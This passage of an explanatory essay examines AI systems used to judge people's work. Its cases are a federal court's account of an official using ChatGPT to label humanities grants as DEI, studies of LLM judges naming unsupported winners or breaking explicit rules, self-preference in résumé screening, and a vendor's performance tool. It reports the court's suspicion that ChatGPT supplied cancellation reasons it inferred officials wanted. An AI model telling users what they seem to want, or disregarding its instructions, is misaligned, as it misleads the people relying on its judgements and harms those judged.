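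Britain has no equivalent law, and Pannini and Benassi want the country to require meaningful human oversight. The union representatives they interviewed often heard about a new system only after management had decided to adopt it. Even under the EU's rules, a call centre would need to do more than let managers change a score. Many managers in the British study couldn't explain to an agent how the software had reached a score, so they would need training first.

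## The US humanities grants that ChatGPT was asked to classify

Call-centre software usually applies a rubric that somebody wrote, even if the agents never see it. In March 2025, an American official used ChatGPT to classify more than a thousand humanities grants by a term he had not defined.

The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency Congress created in 1965 to fund work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. In early April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 of them, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and individual grant-holders sued. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (May 2026), federal judge Colleen McMahon reconstructed how the government had reviewed the grants, using emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

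The lawsuit produced evidence that is hard to get from a workplace: the exact question, the model's answers, and a sworn account from the man who asked. Grant-holders aren't employees, and the review didn't assess how well they were doing their work. But a manager who asks a chatbot whether somebody is "a team player" also relies on an undefined term, and the employee may never find out that the question was asked.

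### Who ran the review

An application to the NEH normally goes through expert panels, the agency's staff and a national council before the chair decides. The agency almost never cancelled a grant it had awarded. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only a couple of cancellations, which involved people who had broken the terms of their grants.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to end grants for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the awards made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

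Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had set up that January, then took over the review. Both were in their twenties and had no previous experience in government or managing grants. By the time they met the NEH's leaders on 12 March, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "immigrants" and "melting pot". He had sorted the grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he later admitted were subjective.

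Fox next looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He submitted their descriptions to ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be under 120 characters and begin with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. Fox also told the model not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description", according to a list of the evidence later published by one of the plaintiffs, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026). Some of the answers contained those phrases anyway.

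Fox gave ChatGPT only the short description of each grant from the NEH's spreadsheet, without the application or the experts' reviews, which he and Cavanaugh didn't read either. Fox also testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted "DEI".

He pasted the answers word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale" and combined them with the staff's ratings. According to ACLS, he marked every grant that the staff had flagged as involving DEI, which erased the staff's distinction between weak and strong connections.

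The list went to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, who didn't know that Fox had used ChatGPT. In an email on 1 April, McDonald wrote that a project should keep its funding if the rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but he conceded that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation, and DOGE sent the termination letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

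### Reconciling the counts

The numbers in the case describe different sets of grants:

| Number of grants | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1,295 | DOGE's list of 12 March, titled "Biden Grants" |
| 1,162 | Descriptions that Fox submitted to ChatGPT |
| 1,057 | Grants that DOGE ended because it considered them DEI |
| About 1,477 | Grants on DOGE's "to cancel" lists |
| About 40 | Grants from Biden's presidency that DOGE spared |

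Fox's spreadsheet has 1,162 descriptions, in rows 2 to 1,163. Dividing 1,057 by 1,162 gives 91%, but that may not be the share ChatGPT flagged, because the staff's ratings also fed into the lists and McMahon doesn't say how many of the 1,057 grants got their label from ChatGPT.

The reported sums also differ. DOGE publicly claimed $163 million in savings, well above the "over $100 million" in the court's account, and DOGE's March list showed about $322 million still unspent.

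### What the answers imply about DEI

Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish between ambiguous terms, which have several separate meanings, and vague ones, which have a single meaning with unclear boundaries. "DEI" is both. It could mean a programme that promotes diversity (for instance in hiring), any work about a disadvantaged group, or any attempt to open something up to more people. Even someone who settled on work about a disadvantaged group would have to decide whether a book with one chapter on such a group counted.

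Fox asked for a yes or no in under 120 characters, which left ChatGPT little room to explain that the answer depends on how an ambiguous term is defined. This made ambiguity collapse more likely, in which a model picks one reading of such a term.

Asked whether each grant was DEI, ChatGPT answered yes for one that would have paid for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, because the project aimed to "uplift and recognize" their contributions. It answered no for a project in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss war literature, because that project "focuses on veterans". Both projects focused on veterans, so the deciding difference seems to have been ethnicity, which implies that work about a minority group is DEI.

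The Boston Symphony Orchestra had a grant to digitise radio recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979. The project did not focus on any minority group, but ChatGPT still classified it as DEI, saying that preserving the recordings and making them accessible shares "valuable cultural heritage". By that reasoning, almost everything the NEH funds would count as DEI, including the discussions in West Texas.

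Another grant supported a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes. ChatGPT answered yes, summarized the project and added the tag "#DEI". It gave no reason, so the answer doesn't show how ChatGPT interpreted DEI.

The table applies each of the three readings to these projects.

| Project | Promotes a diversity programme? | About a disadvantaged group? | Opens culture to more people? | ChatGPT's answer |
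|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese American veterans | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| War literature in West Texas | No | No | Yes | No |
| Boston Pops recordings | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plastics in American cities | No | No | No | Yes |

None of the readings produces all four of ChatGPT's answers, so the model didn't apply one definition throughout. McMahon chose some of these examples to show how incoherent the labels were, so we can't use them to estimate how often the model went wrong.

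Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that one interpretation will spread everywhere, but here the interpretation seems to have changed from one grant to the next. If ChatGPT had applied one bad definition throughout, McDonald could have disputed it. Instead, he would have had to argue about each grant separately, and DOGE wanted to finish within days.

### How much came from the model

The officials had widened the standard before ChatGPT saw any grants. In one order, Trump told agencies to identify grantees who had received money to "provide or advance" DEI. Fox asked ChatGPT whether a project related to DEI "at all". A book attacking diversity training would relate to DEI without advancing it, so an accurate model should have answered yes to Fox's question and no to a question based on the order.

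The officials also decided what to do with the answers. Of the 1,477 grants on the "to cancel" lists, 1,057 had the DEI label, so DOGE cancelled about 420 without it. Cavanaugh agreed under oath that a grant related to DEI couldn't be on the "keep" list, so the 40 or so grants that DOGE kept presumably had no label either. That makes about 460 unlabelled grants, of which DOGE kept roughly 9%.

So DOGE cancelled the grants that ChatGPT linked to DEI and most of the others as well. The grants that survived were mostly for archives, such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. McMahon found that DOGE ended the 1,057 grants solely because of their supposed connection to DEI. But if DOGE had cancelled them at the same rate as the grants without that label, about nine in ten would still have ended. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate".

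ChatGPT had more influence over the reasons. How much depends on the grant:

- **Projects about minorities.** Fox's keyword list shows that he was already looking for these. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War. Fox testified that ChatGPT had been right to call it DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". He said this months later, as a defendant, so it may not be what he thought at the time, but it fits his earlier searches.
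- **Projects like the Boston Pops recordings.** Neither the president's order nor Fox's keywords clearly explain these labels. They probably came from the model, helped by the words "at all".

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had supplied reasons to cancel grants because it inferred that the officials wanted them. That is plausible, but a broad question would produce many yeses even without such an inference. Rerunning the same descriptions, first without "at all" in the prompt and then with a definition of DEI, would help separate the two explanations.

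Two of the harms in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' taxonomy fit this case, though imperfectly. One is "displacement of interpretive authority", a shift in the power to decide what a term means from publicly accountable people to those who design and deploy a model. At the NEH, that power moved twice. Congress had given authority over grants to the agency's chair, with advice from the council, and DOGE took control without using AI. Fox then left part of the job to ChatGPT, which gave OpenAI's training some influence over what DEI meant in a federal decision. The first move did more damage, because the officials could have reached nearly the same total without ChatGPT, using a list of dates.

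The other harm is normative smuggling, where the model's criteria replace the user's reasons without the user noticing. This describes McDonald's position better than Fox's. Fox said he used ChatGPT to "highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, so he was looking for reasons and had few of his own for the model to replace. McDonald received a spreadsheet that looked as if somebody had assessed every project. When lawyers later showed him the rationale for a project to digitise books with movable flaps, he said it mischaracterised the grant.

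### Who is responsible for a model's answer

The government defended the cancellations as a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and reduce spending. It said McDonald had made the final decision and the government had no duty to subsidise every kind of protected speech. It denied classifying grants by race, sex or other protected characteristics. It also argued that grant disputes are contract disputes and belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the government.

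On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds:

1. The cancellations violated the First Amendment, because DOGE had penalised grant-holders for views it associated with DEI and for their supposed connection to the Biden administration.
2. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose grants.
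3. DOGE had no legal authority over NEH grants, so its officials could not decide which ones to end.

The government's best precedent was *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let the government exclude abortion from a family-planning programme it funded. But Congress itself had imposed that limit, whereas it had told the NEH to support work on minority cultures. McMahon accepted that a new administration may prefer different projects in future, but DOGE treated a project's focus on minority cultures as a reason to take back money the NEH had already awarded.

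One objection to McMahon's First Amendment reasoning is that Fox's question sorted grants by topic, since it would flag a book attacking DEI as easily as one praising it. The government has more freedom to choose which topics to fund than which views. McMahon answers that DOGE cancelled the grants because it perceived a disfavoured view in them, whether or not the view was there. Her other two grounds don't depend on this point.

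McMahon also read the government as suggesting that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. In the passage she quotes from its brief, the government makes a milder claim, that Fox only used ChatGPT to bring out context and inform the rationale. She rejected the argument either way, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that he had saved because he disagreed with ChatGPT's "yes". She held that a model's classifications become the government's own when the government adopts them in an official decision.

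That principle was easy to apply here because Fox copied the answers and later defended several of them. A harder case would be one where an official writes a careful definition, checks every answer and overrules some, but the model's answers still favour certain groups in ways the official can't see. Under McMahon's principle, the government would be responsible for any answer it adopted. The plaintiffs might still struggle to prove discrimination, since a rule that looks neutral generally violates equal protection only if somebody intended it to discriminate.

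The written explanations therefore helped the plaintiffs a great deal. Hundreds of them gave a group's race, sex or religion as the reason for answering yes. If Fox had asked for a score from 1 to 10 instead, the plaintiffs would have had to infer the pattern from the numbers.

McMahon said it didn't matter whether the labels were coherent. Using a perfect DEI classifier would have been just as unlawful, because the purpose was unconstitutional and DOGE lacked the authority. The Houston teachers' lawsuit, by contrast, got as far as it did because the teachers couldn't check whether their scores were correct.

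The ruling gives private employers little direct guidance, since the constitutional rights involved protect people against the government. But its reasoning about responsibility would be easy to apply to a manager who picks a chatbot, writes a vague question and pastes the answer into a performance review.

### What the lawsuit changed

The termination letters didn't mention ChatGPT, so a grant-holder whose project it had misread couldn't have learned that from the letter. In one version, DOGE told grant-holders that the NEH was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda".

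The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. In December 2025 McMahon ordered it to produce the rest, and it produced about 3,700 more. When she temporarily halted the cancellations in 2025, she didn't think the plaintiffs had yet shown that they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority. The new emails and testimony helped them win on that claim too.

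Her order declared the cancellations "without legal effect", according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge ruled DOGE grant cuts violated First and Fifth Amendments*, and CBS News reported that it barred the administration from enforcing them. Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* reported that the government also had to withdraw its letters but didn't have to pay the grants immediately. To enforce a right to payment, grant-holders may need to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims.

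The delay matters because some grant recipients had given up other income. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, said that her $60,000 fellowship required her to take leave from teaching. DOGE cancelled the rest of the fellowship three months into its one-year term.

The federal appeals court in New York is still considering whether the cancellations violated equal protection, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The plaintiffs won on that question in the lower court, which implies that the government has appealed. The plaintiffs have also appealed McMahon's earlier dismissal of other claims, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* dates to August 2025. Those claims concern the closure of NEH programmes and cuts to its staff, so winning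 them wouldn't settle who is responsible for ChatGPT's labels.

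## What a language model adds when the rubric does not decide

Fox never defined DEI, so ChatGPT had to supply a meaning. An employer who defines every term in a rubric can still leave a value judgement to the model by not saying how to weigh the criteria against each other.

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Zhuangzhuang Pan and colleagues test what language-model judges do when nobody has set that trade-off. They call a verdict "silent value completion" when it names a winner the rubric doesn't determine and leaves unstated the extra premise it needs. The term describes only the verdict, not what happened inside the model.

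### When a rubric supports a winner

Suppose the rubric for the patient agent and the quick agent on the support desk now has four criteria, each scored pass (1) or fail (0). Each agent passes two.

| Criterion | Patient agent | Quick agent | Difference | Care-first weight | Speed-first weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the customer's distress | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Checked that the fix had worked | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
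| Replied within a minute | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Closed the ticket within ten minutes | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The difference is the patient agent's result minus the quick agent's. Multiplying each difference by its weight and adding up the results gives the patient agent's lead:

- care first: 0.35 + 0.35 − 0.15 − 0.15 = +0.40, so the patient agent wins by 0.70 to 0.30
- speed first: 0.15 + 0.15 − 0.35 − 0.35 = −0.40, so the quick agent wins by 0.70 to 0.30

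If the rubric allows both weightings and everything in between, the lead can be anything from −0.40 to +0.40. Pan and colleagues work with this range, the interval of possible utility differences. In general, if x₁, x₂ and so on are the differences and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1, the lead is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … The interval runs from the smallest lead to the largest across all the weightings that the rubric allows. Their rule has three outcomes:

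- If the whole interval is above zero, the patient agent wins.
- If the whole interval is below zero, the quick agent wins.
- Otherwise, the rubric supports no winner.

The rubric supports a winner only if every allowed weighting favours the same agent. An employer can get a winner by allowing fewer weightings. If the two care criteria must together carry at least 60% of the weight, the interval shrinks to between +0.20 and +0.40, and the patient agent wins. If the employer says only that care matters at least as much as speed, the interval runs from 0 to +0.40, and there is still no winner because equal weights produce a tie.

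Many rubrics don't include weights. If all we know is that every criterion counts for something, one agent beats another only if it does at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one, which is called Pareto dominance. If each agent does better on at least one criterion, the rubric doesn't determine a winner.

The method lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, so the employer would have to write a separate rule for any criterion that works as a veto, such as never lying to a customer.

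### Naming winners against instructions

Most tests of language-model judges check whether they agree with people, which doesn't show whether the rubric supported the verdict. Pan and colleagues therefore built TradeoffBench, a set of 4,200 pairs of answers to simple problems, such as whether 66 or 11 is larger. Each answer passes or fails on five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, length and use of a required word. In one pair, both answers correctly pick 66, but one leaves out a required fact and the other is too long. The criteria conflict like this in 1,345 pairs. In another 2,566, one answer passes every criterion the other passes and at least one more. In the remaining 289, the answers tie on every criterion.

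In the main test, six openly available models saw only a list of which answer had done better on each criterion, not the answers themselves, so they had no text to misread. The instructions required them to label every conflict "underdetermined" and forbade them to infer weights, set priorities or go with the majority of criteria. All six either had no reasoning mode or ran with it switched off.

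All six models got every dominance case and every tie right. But in the conflicts, GLM-4-9B named a winner 81% of the time, Mistral-Small-24B did so 9% of the time, and the other four ranged from 10% to 26%.

Some of these choices depended only on the order of the answers. When the researchers swapped the two answers, GLM-4-9B picked the first one in both orders in 766 of the 1,345 conflicts. Across the six models, 577 choices stayed with the same answer after the swap. All 577 went to the answer that had won on more criteria, even though the instructions had banned deciding by majority.

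Counting criteria gives each one the same weight, so it is less neutral than it seems. Imagine an agent who greets the customer, uses their name, replies promptly and says goodbye, but doesn't fix the problem. A colleague does none of that but fixes it. The first agent wins by four criteria to one. If fixing the problem carries 60% of the weight and the others 10% each, the colleague wins by 0.60 to 0.40. Counting also gives whoever drafts the list influence over the result. An employer who splits speed into three criteria and leaves care as one gives speed three times the weight of care, perhaps without noticing.

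Majority voting can't separate the patient agent from the quick one, since each wins on two criteria. TradeoffBench has 518 conflicts with tied counts, and no model made a stable choice on any of them. Mistral-Small-24B and EXAONE-4.0-32B always left them undetermined. The other four sometimes picked a winner, but it was always the answer listed first, as with GLM-4-9B in 382 of the 518. A support desk using such a model could end up choosing between two people by the order of their files.

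A weak judge may disregard what a criterion says. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* describes an experiment that reversed the criterion for each answer to a health question without changing the answer. The verdict should have flipped every time, but it flipped in only 17% of cases for one set of answers and 32% for another. The judge was a small, older model, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of the reversals may have been faulty.

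### What better reasoning fixes

Reasoning models follow the rule almost perfectly. Pan and colleagues tested three models with reasoning switched on, using every possible combination of results on five criteria, in both orders and several formats. The models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements about conflicts and made no mistakes in 3,402 judgements about dominance and ties. In one of the two failures, the model identified a four-to-one conflict but still picked the winner on four criteria.

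But a model can only follow a rule that somebody has written. The researchers also gave GPT-6.1-sol, an advanced OpenAI model, the full text of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, making 400 cases. The model named no winners when the prompt included the rule. A second prompt asked for a comparison on each criterion and an overall assessment, without mentioning trade-offs. With that prompt, the model named a winner in 176 cases (44%), although it could have answered "underdetermined". In 119 of those cases (29.8% of all 400), it gave no premise to justify the choice. Often it just listed the results for each criterion and added a verdict. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

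Whether GPT-6.1-sol named a winner depended heavily on how the criteria split:

| Criteria won by each answer | Cases | Cases with a winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 148 | 8 (5%) |
| 2 and 2 | 24 | 2 (8%) |
| 2 and 1 | 156 | 103 (66%) |
| 3 and 2 | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| 3 and 1 | 42 | 35 (83%) |
| 4 and 1 | 24 | 23 (96%) |

So a strong model would probably decline to choose between the patient agent and the quick one, because each passed a different two of the four criteria. If the employer added a fifth criterion that only the quick agent passed, the model would probably choose the quick agent, though only six test cases had a three-to-two split.

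An ordinary prompt gives a model less room to decline to choose. When the researchers asked the six smaller models which answer was better overall, allowing a tie as the only other answer, each model picked a winner in at least 96% of 849 conflicts. A manager who asks a chatbot which of two people did better asks much the same question.

GPT-6.1-sol stated its premises more often when the text was longer and more natural. The researchers gave it pairs of chatbot answers that people had compared for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. With no trade-off specified, it picked a winner in 36 cases where it identified a conflict, and it stated a premise in 29 of them. An employee who sees a premise such as "truthfulness matters more here" can at least dispute it.

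A model can apply the rule correctly and still reach the wrong result if it misjudges the individual criteria. In 23 of these pairs, four people agreed on which answer was better on each criterion, and the criteria favored different answers. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid attempts, because it had scored the criteria differently from the four people and its scores did not conflict.

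People also disagree about the missing trade-off. In 7 of those 23 pairs, the four people agreed on which answer did better on every criterion but split on which they preferred overall. They can't settle who is right by reasoning more, because they disagree about what matters more.

### Declaring the trade-off and living with undecided cases

The remedy that Pan and colleagues propose has three steps:

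1. Use ordinary code to calculate whether the rubric supports a winner.
2. If it doesn't, leave the case undecided, or write down an extra premise about the weights and calculate again.
3. Check how often the results match the overall judgement of the person whose standard the score should reflect.

The first step leaves many cases undecided. The researchers applied it to 30,425 comparisons in which people had rated chatbots on four criteria. With no premise about weights, the rule decided 78% of them. The researchers then required each criterion to carry between 20% and 40% of the weight. This settles any case where three criteria oppose one, because the three together carry at least 60%. It doesn't settle a case where two oppose one and the fourth is tied, because each side could carry 40%.

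The new premise raised the share of decided cases only to 80.5%. The added decisions were also less reliable. Where people had an overall preference, the rule contradicted it in 3.9% of the added cases, compared with 0.9% of the cases that needed no premise.

A manager who has to rank 50 agents for a bonus may not accept a rubric that leaves a fifth of comparisons undecided. The gaps matter much less to a manager deciding whom to coach, because an assessment like "good at care, slow to reply" is more useful for coaching than a rank.

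Some managers may find it hard to express their priorities as percentages. The researchers tried inferring each person's weights from up to four sample comparisons in which the criteria conflicted. This settled only another 2.3% of cases, and 15% of the new decisions contradicted the person's own preference. For 2 of the 80 people, no set of weights fitted their answers.

The third step guards against a larger error. The rule contradicted people's overall preferences in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used each person's own scores on the criteria, but in 28.8% when the researchers substituted the average scores of three other people. A support desk could therefore declare its weights, calculate correctly and still get verdicts that the team leader rejects, because the scores reflected somebody else's idea of "caring".

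All of these figures come from arithmetic problems and chatbot answers, not employees' work. The same mathematics would apply to a support desk, but the rates could be quite different.

### A preference for machine-written résumés

A model can also add a criterion that nobody wrote, such as a preference for a certain style of prose. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested this on 2,245 human-written résumés from before language models were in wide use. They removed the opening summary from each résumé and had several models write a replacement based on the rest. For each person, each model then compared its own summary with a human-written one and picked the stronger.

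The larger models picked their own summaries more often than human-written ones, by 67 to 82 percentage points, after the researchers controlled for features such as length, vocabulary and tone. GPT-4o's gap of 82 points means it would pick its own summary about 91 times in 100.

The models may have written better summaries in ways those controls didn't capture. To check, the researchers asked people to compare some of the pairs without knowing who had written what. The three models in this check tended to pick their own summaries even when the human judges preferred the human-written one. But only three people judged each type of comparison, and each saw just 30 pairs.

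Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five human-written résumés and five versions with summaries written by the evaluating model, competing for four interviews. Depending on the occupation, the versions with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

They then tried two ways to reduce the preference. One was to tell the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. The other was to combine its votes with those of two much smaller models that showed little preference for their own writing.

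| Evaluating model | Original gap | Told to ignore the source | Voting with two small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

Voting seems to work better, but a panel in which two of the three voters chose at random would achieve much of the same reduction in bias. Its gap would be exactly half that of the remaining voter, so GPT-4o's 82 points would fall to 41. The real panels did somewhat better than that. The experiment didn't test whether the panels could recognise strong résumés, which an employer should check before adopting one.

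### Whether models prefer their own writing

In the comparisons with human writing, the evaluator had always written the machine summary itself, so the result could reflect a preference for machine-written prose in general. When Xu and colleagues compared models with one another, the results were mixed. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 12 points after the same controls, but GPT-4o also preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

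*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues that can separate a model's preference for its own writing from a preference for model-written text in general. Five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, and each then chose between human-written descriptions and those by every model, including itself. For products, the models picked their own descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time. Across all three datasets the difference was 1.9 points, which could easily be chance, though the test could have missed a real difference of up to about three points. The shared preference was far larger. Each model picked GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges picked them 36% of the time.

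Newer models share preferences too, but some also favour their own writing. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, then had nine of those models score the letters. The evaluators largely agreed on which models wrote the best letters. Some also scored their own letters higher, most clearly DeepSeek V4 Flash, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no such tendency.

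The preferences shrank when the evaluators could also see the candidate's CV. The average advantage of the most favoured writer fell by about three-quarters. The gaps in the résumé study, where evaluators saw only the summaries, may therefore be smaller for complete applications.

The remaining effect could still keep someone from getting an interview. Pagan and colleagues gave strong candidates letters from one model and weaker candidates letters from another. In the worst pairing, the choice of model alone pushed about two of 25 strong candidates behind weaker ones.

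If each evaluator favoured only its own writing, applicants would have to guess which model the employer uses. If the evaluators share a preference, any popular commercial model should help, and the disadvantage falls on people who write without a model or use a weaker one. In the cover-letter study, every evaluator marked down letters from the two small models that applicants can run free on a laptop.

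### Why a second model is a weak check

An employer worried about one model's judgement might ask another to check it. Houston's principals were a weak check because they had reasons to copy the formula, but two models can make the same mistake even if neither sees the other's verdict.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared models on about 5,000 judgements that people had already made about material ranging from chemistry answers to essays. One of them, Jev, returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. They expected Jev to make mistakes on different cases from a language-model judge because it works so differently.

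The researchers took 84 of the errors Jev was most confident about and looked at how three language models judged the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about half if the models had erred independently. The same companies' more expensive models repeated 95% of the errors. Combining several judges into a jury didn't clearly beat the best single judge.

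An "error" here means a departure from the human label. Several people had judged the item in 72 of the 84 errors, and they disagreed in 62 of those cases. Jev may have given a defensible minority answer in some of the 62, which makes the models look less mistaken. But if people are divided over whether a reply counts as helpful and the models all take the same side, an employee on the other side will keep getting marked down, and a second model will seem to confirm each judgment.

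### Second-language writing

The same study includes essays by people learning English. Human raters put 36% of their marks at level 4 or 5, the top of the scale, while Jev and the three language models never put more than about 4% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed conventions that the written rubric left out. The rubric also described the highest level of grammar as "native-like", which a model might apply more strictly than a teacher would. But Perplexity's Decider, a system of the same type as Jev, matched the human marks almost as often as the raters matched one another, so automated judges don't have to be this harsh.

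Some models err in the other direction. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) describes an earlier test of a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 on 880 English essays by native speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. The model was more lenient than human raters with all four groups, and most lenient with the German speakers. If it scored job applicants, a German speaker would have an advantage over a French speaker who wrote equally well.

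A model can agree with human raters and still be unfair. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026) compared how native speakers and six language models rated emails by native and non-native writers of Japanese. Both the speakers and the models rated the non-native writers lower, especially for fluency. The paper concludes that models would mark such writers down in hiring even if nothing but their writing revealed who they were. It presents this as extending earlier findings of bias against dialects and non-native writing in English.

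Whether the lower rating is a mistake depends on the job. A translator needs to write fluently, but a support agent may only need to explain a refund clearly. If the rubric requires "professional" emails and doesn't mention fluency, the model may penalise an accurate but slightly awkward reply, and its rating would pass a check against native speakers' ratings.

An employer can test for this by keeping the substance fixed and changing the language. *Style over Substance?* (2026) does this with research papers, rewriting each one at different levels of English and of expressed confidence before a model reviews it. It also cites preliminary evidence that human reviewers rate identical research lower when the English seems non-native. A support desk could run the same test on a few dozen real replies, and a drop in scores would show how much weight the model puts on polish.

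### Good work that the rubric did not foresee

Some good work doesn't fit the rubric. Law exams have long had this problem, because a legal question can have several defensible answers. In *SoK*, a review of research on grading law exams, Nagl (2026) reports that human graders often disagree. In one German study, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 practice exams, and the highest and lowest marks for each exam differed by an average of 6.5 points on an 18-point scale.

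Nagl found that writing a rubric for the specific task is the most effective way to bring a language model's marks closer to those of human graders. But German law forbids examiners from marking a solution wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, even if it differs from the sample solution. Nagl found no study that had tested a language model on such solutions.

A support agent could easily do something the rubric didn't anticipate. Suppose the rubric rewards offering a refund, but the agent instead finds a setting that makes the product work while the customer is still on the line. A model that follows the rubric closely would fail the agent on that criterion. For exams, Nagl proposes having the model flag answers that the rubric didn't anticipate and having the examiner read every script anyway. On a support desk, a manager would have to read every conversation, which employers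 buy these systems to avoid.

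## How a model's standards spread through a company

In September 2024 the HR software company Rippling launched Talent Signal, a tool for managers who don't have time to read everything their new staff produce. According to Rippling's *Meet Talent Signal*, the tool analyzes an employee's first 90 days of work, such as engineers' source code and support agents' emails and chats, with salespeople's calls to be added later. It then labels the employee "high potential", "typical" or "pay attention".

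An AI product that evaluates work can apply the same idea of good work to every new hire at every company that buys it, while a manager who misjudges people affects one team.

### Where Talent Signal's rubric comes from

Josh Bersin, an HR analyst who appeared on stage at the launch, describes three sources for the standard in *Can AI Do Performance Reviews?*:

1. A broad rubric that Rippling developed from its clients' data, which the system applies to measures such as closed deals or closed support cases.
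2. The habits of high performers. If the best salespeople are all inquisitive, the system judges the others on how inquisitive they are.
3. The employer's own rubric, which can tell the system to value collaboration, say, or innovation.

The employer writes only one part of the standard, the rubric. A company without a rubric gets a standard made from other companies' data and the habits of its own top performers. Rippling trained the first version of the tool on its own workforce and a group of test customers, so Rippling's idea of a good engineer may have shaped how the tool rates engineers at other companies.

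Copying the habits of high performers can go wrong even when those habits really are more common among them. Suppose a company has 50 salespeople, ten of them top sellers. Eight of the ten (80%) ask customers a lot of questions, compared with 20 of the other 40 (50%). A system that rewards asking questions would favour 20 people who aren't top sellers and mark down two of the best. Asking questions may not increase sales either, since top sellers might just get customers with more time to talk.

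Talent Signal also gives advice and might, for example, encourage a support agent to acknowledge customers' emotions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rippling Introduces AI-Based Tool to Evaluate Worker Performance* (2024). That is often good advice, and the patient agent on the support desk already follows it. But a customer who only wants a refund link may find the acknowledgment tiresome, and an agent who wants a better label has a reason to offer it anyway.

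Rippling calls the tool's assessment "independent" and "fact-based", and says it gives new hires a better chance of being noticed for their work. It also says the tool will never replace a manager's overall assessment and that a human must judge the quality of each signal. For "high potential" and "pay attention" employees, the manager gets a detailed report with links to examples, which makes those labels easier to check than a bare number. But Bersin reports that managers decide whether to share the feedback, so an employee might never see the evidence. The manager can respond to a label with a thumbs up or down, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted by Carrier Management (2025). A thumbs down doesn't identify which part of the standard was wrong.

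Talent Signal's current status is unclear. In a job advert titled *Product Lead, Talent Planning*, Rippling said the tool was still in an early access programme and that it wanted to add signals including "velocity", "presence" and "communication mastery". "Presence" could mean being online, coming to the office or speaking up in meetings, and each would favour different people. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Rippling was selling the tool. By March 2026, Rippling's advert for the same job title no longer mentioned it. Rippling may have dropped the product or folded it into another one, but the change in the advert is weak evidence of either.

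### JPMorgan's line between writing and scoring

JPMorgan Chase lets managers use its internal chatbot to help write performance reviews. Carrier Management reports that the bank forbids them to use AI to assign performance scores or decide pay or promotions. In its guidance, the bank calls the chatbot's text a "starting point" and holds staff responsible for what they submit, according to Finextra's *JPMorgan lets staff use AI to help write performance reviews*.

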